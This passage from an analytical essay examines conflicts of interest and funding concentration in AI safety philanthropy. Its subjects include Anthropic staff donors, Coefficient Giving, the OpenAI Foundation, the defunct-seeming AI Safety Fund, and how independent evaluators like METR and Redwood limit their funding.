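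There is no sign that this affected Redwood's work. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry as the two companies. But Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives, and the perception that it is close to Anthropic could become a problem once many of its donors are Anthropic's owners and staff.

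A hypothetical evaluator gets 60% of its income from people with Anthropic shares, and it finds a serious flaw in an Anthropic model the week before the model's release. Nobody tells the director to keep quiet, but she knows that publishing could lower the share price, and with it next year's donations. She might publish anyway. Bias is more likely to affect her earlier decision about which company's models to examine first, and it would be very hard to spot from a report that is accurate about whatever it covers.

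How serious the conflict is depends on who controls the money:

- **The company.** Anthropic will wholly own its Public Benefit Fund, so an evaluator that took money from it would in effect be taking money from Anthropic.
- **The founders.** They will give as individuals, but through a special share they also control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A separate trust can appoint and remove most of the board.
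- **Ordinary staff.** An engineer has little say over the company's decisions, but her remaining shares still give her an interest in its success.
- **The OpenAI Foundation.** It controls OpenAI, and the head of its resilience programme is an OpenAI co-founder. Grants from it to people who test OpenAI's models have the same problem as grants from a company.

People who welcome the money have two good replies. The first is that staff don't always think like management. Many OpenAI employees objected when their company's president helped to finance Leading the Future, and employees of AI companies paid for much of the super PAC that opposed it. This is real evidence of independence, but mainly in politics. It is weaker evidence of how an employee would react if a group she funded published something that cost her half her savings. Selling her shares mostly removes that worry, so selling early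 reduces the conflict of interest as well as the risk from a crash.

The second reply is that without such funding there may be no scrutiny at all. Berger says that an organisation like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff. He also thinks the people philanthropy trains could later work for regulators. This is a strong argument for accepting the money while the alternatives are so weak, but it doesn't show that an evaluator should accept it without conditions.

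Some evaluators already limit the funding they accept. METR, the other outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. A rule like this is fairly easy to apply to direct payments from a company, but harder to apply to grants from a donor-advised fund, which may not reveal that the donor works at Anthropic, or from an adviser who has pooled the money of a hundred people.

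An evaluator could ask its funders to disclose how much of their money comes from shareholders in the companies it examines, and cap that share. It could also publish how it chooses which models to test. A cap would mean turning down some money, and disclosure could deter donors who prefer to stay anonymous.

OpenAI contributes money to the UK's Alignment Project, but a government institute chooses which research to fund. Researchers therefore don't have to please OpenAI directly, though the company can still stop contributing.

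### What became of the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, set up by four AI companies, never became a large source of money for outside researchers. The 11 grants in its later round averaged about half a million dollars each. Anthropic's 2026 gift to Public First Action was about twice the fund's initial money.

Observer reports that OpenAI contributed $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, "which has since disbanded". This probably refers to the institute rather than the fund, because the Frontier Model Forum announced the 11 grants itself and FAR.AI still listed the fund among its supporters in January 2026.

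The Forum had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. This was useful work, and a researcher funded by four rival companies had less reason to please any one of them. But all four might dislike the same finding, for instance that a safety test they rely on doesn't work. The fund was too small to give the companies much influence over the field, so it is hard to judge how they would have reacted.

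### Politics and the new donors

The new donors may be more exposed to politics than Moskovitz and Tuna, because many of them run or work for a company that needs the government's goodwill. The Trump White House has attacked effective altruism, to which several of Anthropic's founders have ties. After Anthropic announced its fund, a former White House official, Taylor Budowich, publicised a 2010 blog post about charity in which Dario Amodei compared how bad the deaths of an adult and an infant are.

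A founder in this position might avoid funding groups that criticise the government, and might also give to causes it likes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The gift could be sincere, and the founders have so far given too little to show a pattern.

Anthropic says it won't use its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. Donor-advised funds can't pay for political campaigns either. Staff can still sell shares and fund political work themselves, but without a tax deduction or company match. Much of the new money will therefore be easier to spend on research than on advocacy. Policy groups could end up with a smaller share of a much larger total, even if every donor wanted to fund them.

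### Would the field depend less on one funder?

A thousand new donors would make the field less concentrated only if they made different decisions. If the OpenAI Foundation gives AI safety $100 million in 2026 and the other large funders give what the earlier estimates assumed, the field will have about 2.2 effective funders. The table adds a hypothetical $1 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and counts funders by adviser, as before.

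| Who advises the donors of the new $1 billion | Effective funders |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1.6 |
| Coefficient Giving and Longview, half each | 2.2 |
| Five new advisers, with $200 million each | 5.0 |

If everyone asks Coefficient Giving where to give, the field will become more concentrated despite the new donors. This is a realistic possibility, because someone who becomes rich at 30 and has a demanding job will probably want advice, and there may be only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than those with the few Anthropic employees he has met.

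Berger doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to dominate. He said in July that there was a lot of room for other organisations, and he told Smith that he had basically no idea how large his own would become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide for themselves. The OpenAI Foundation could become a large alternative, though it has ties to Coefficient Giving. It hired the head of its health programme from there, and Berger says the two compare notes.

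Five new advisers would bring most of the benefits that Lewars expects from having several large funders. But if Anthropic's share price collapsed, all five would have less to give at the same time. Their $1 billion would be about 39% of the field's money in this example, before counting existing donors' AI investments. Having more people decide where the money goes would not reduce this risk unless the donors had also sold their shares.
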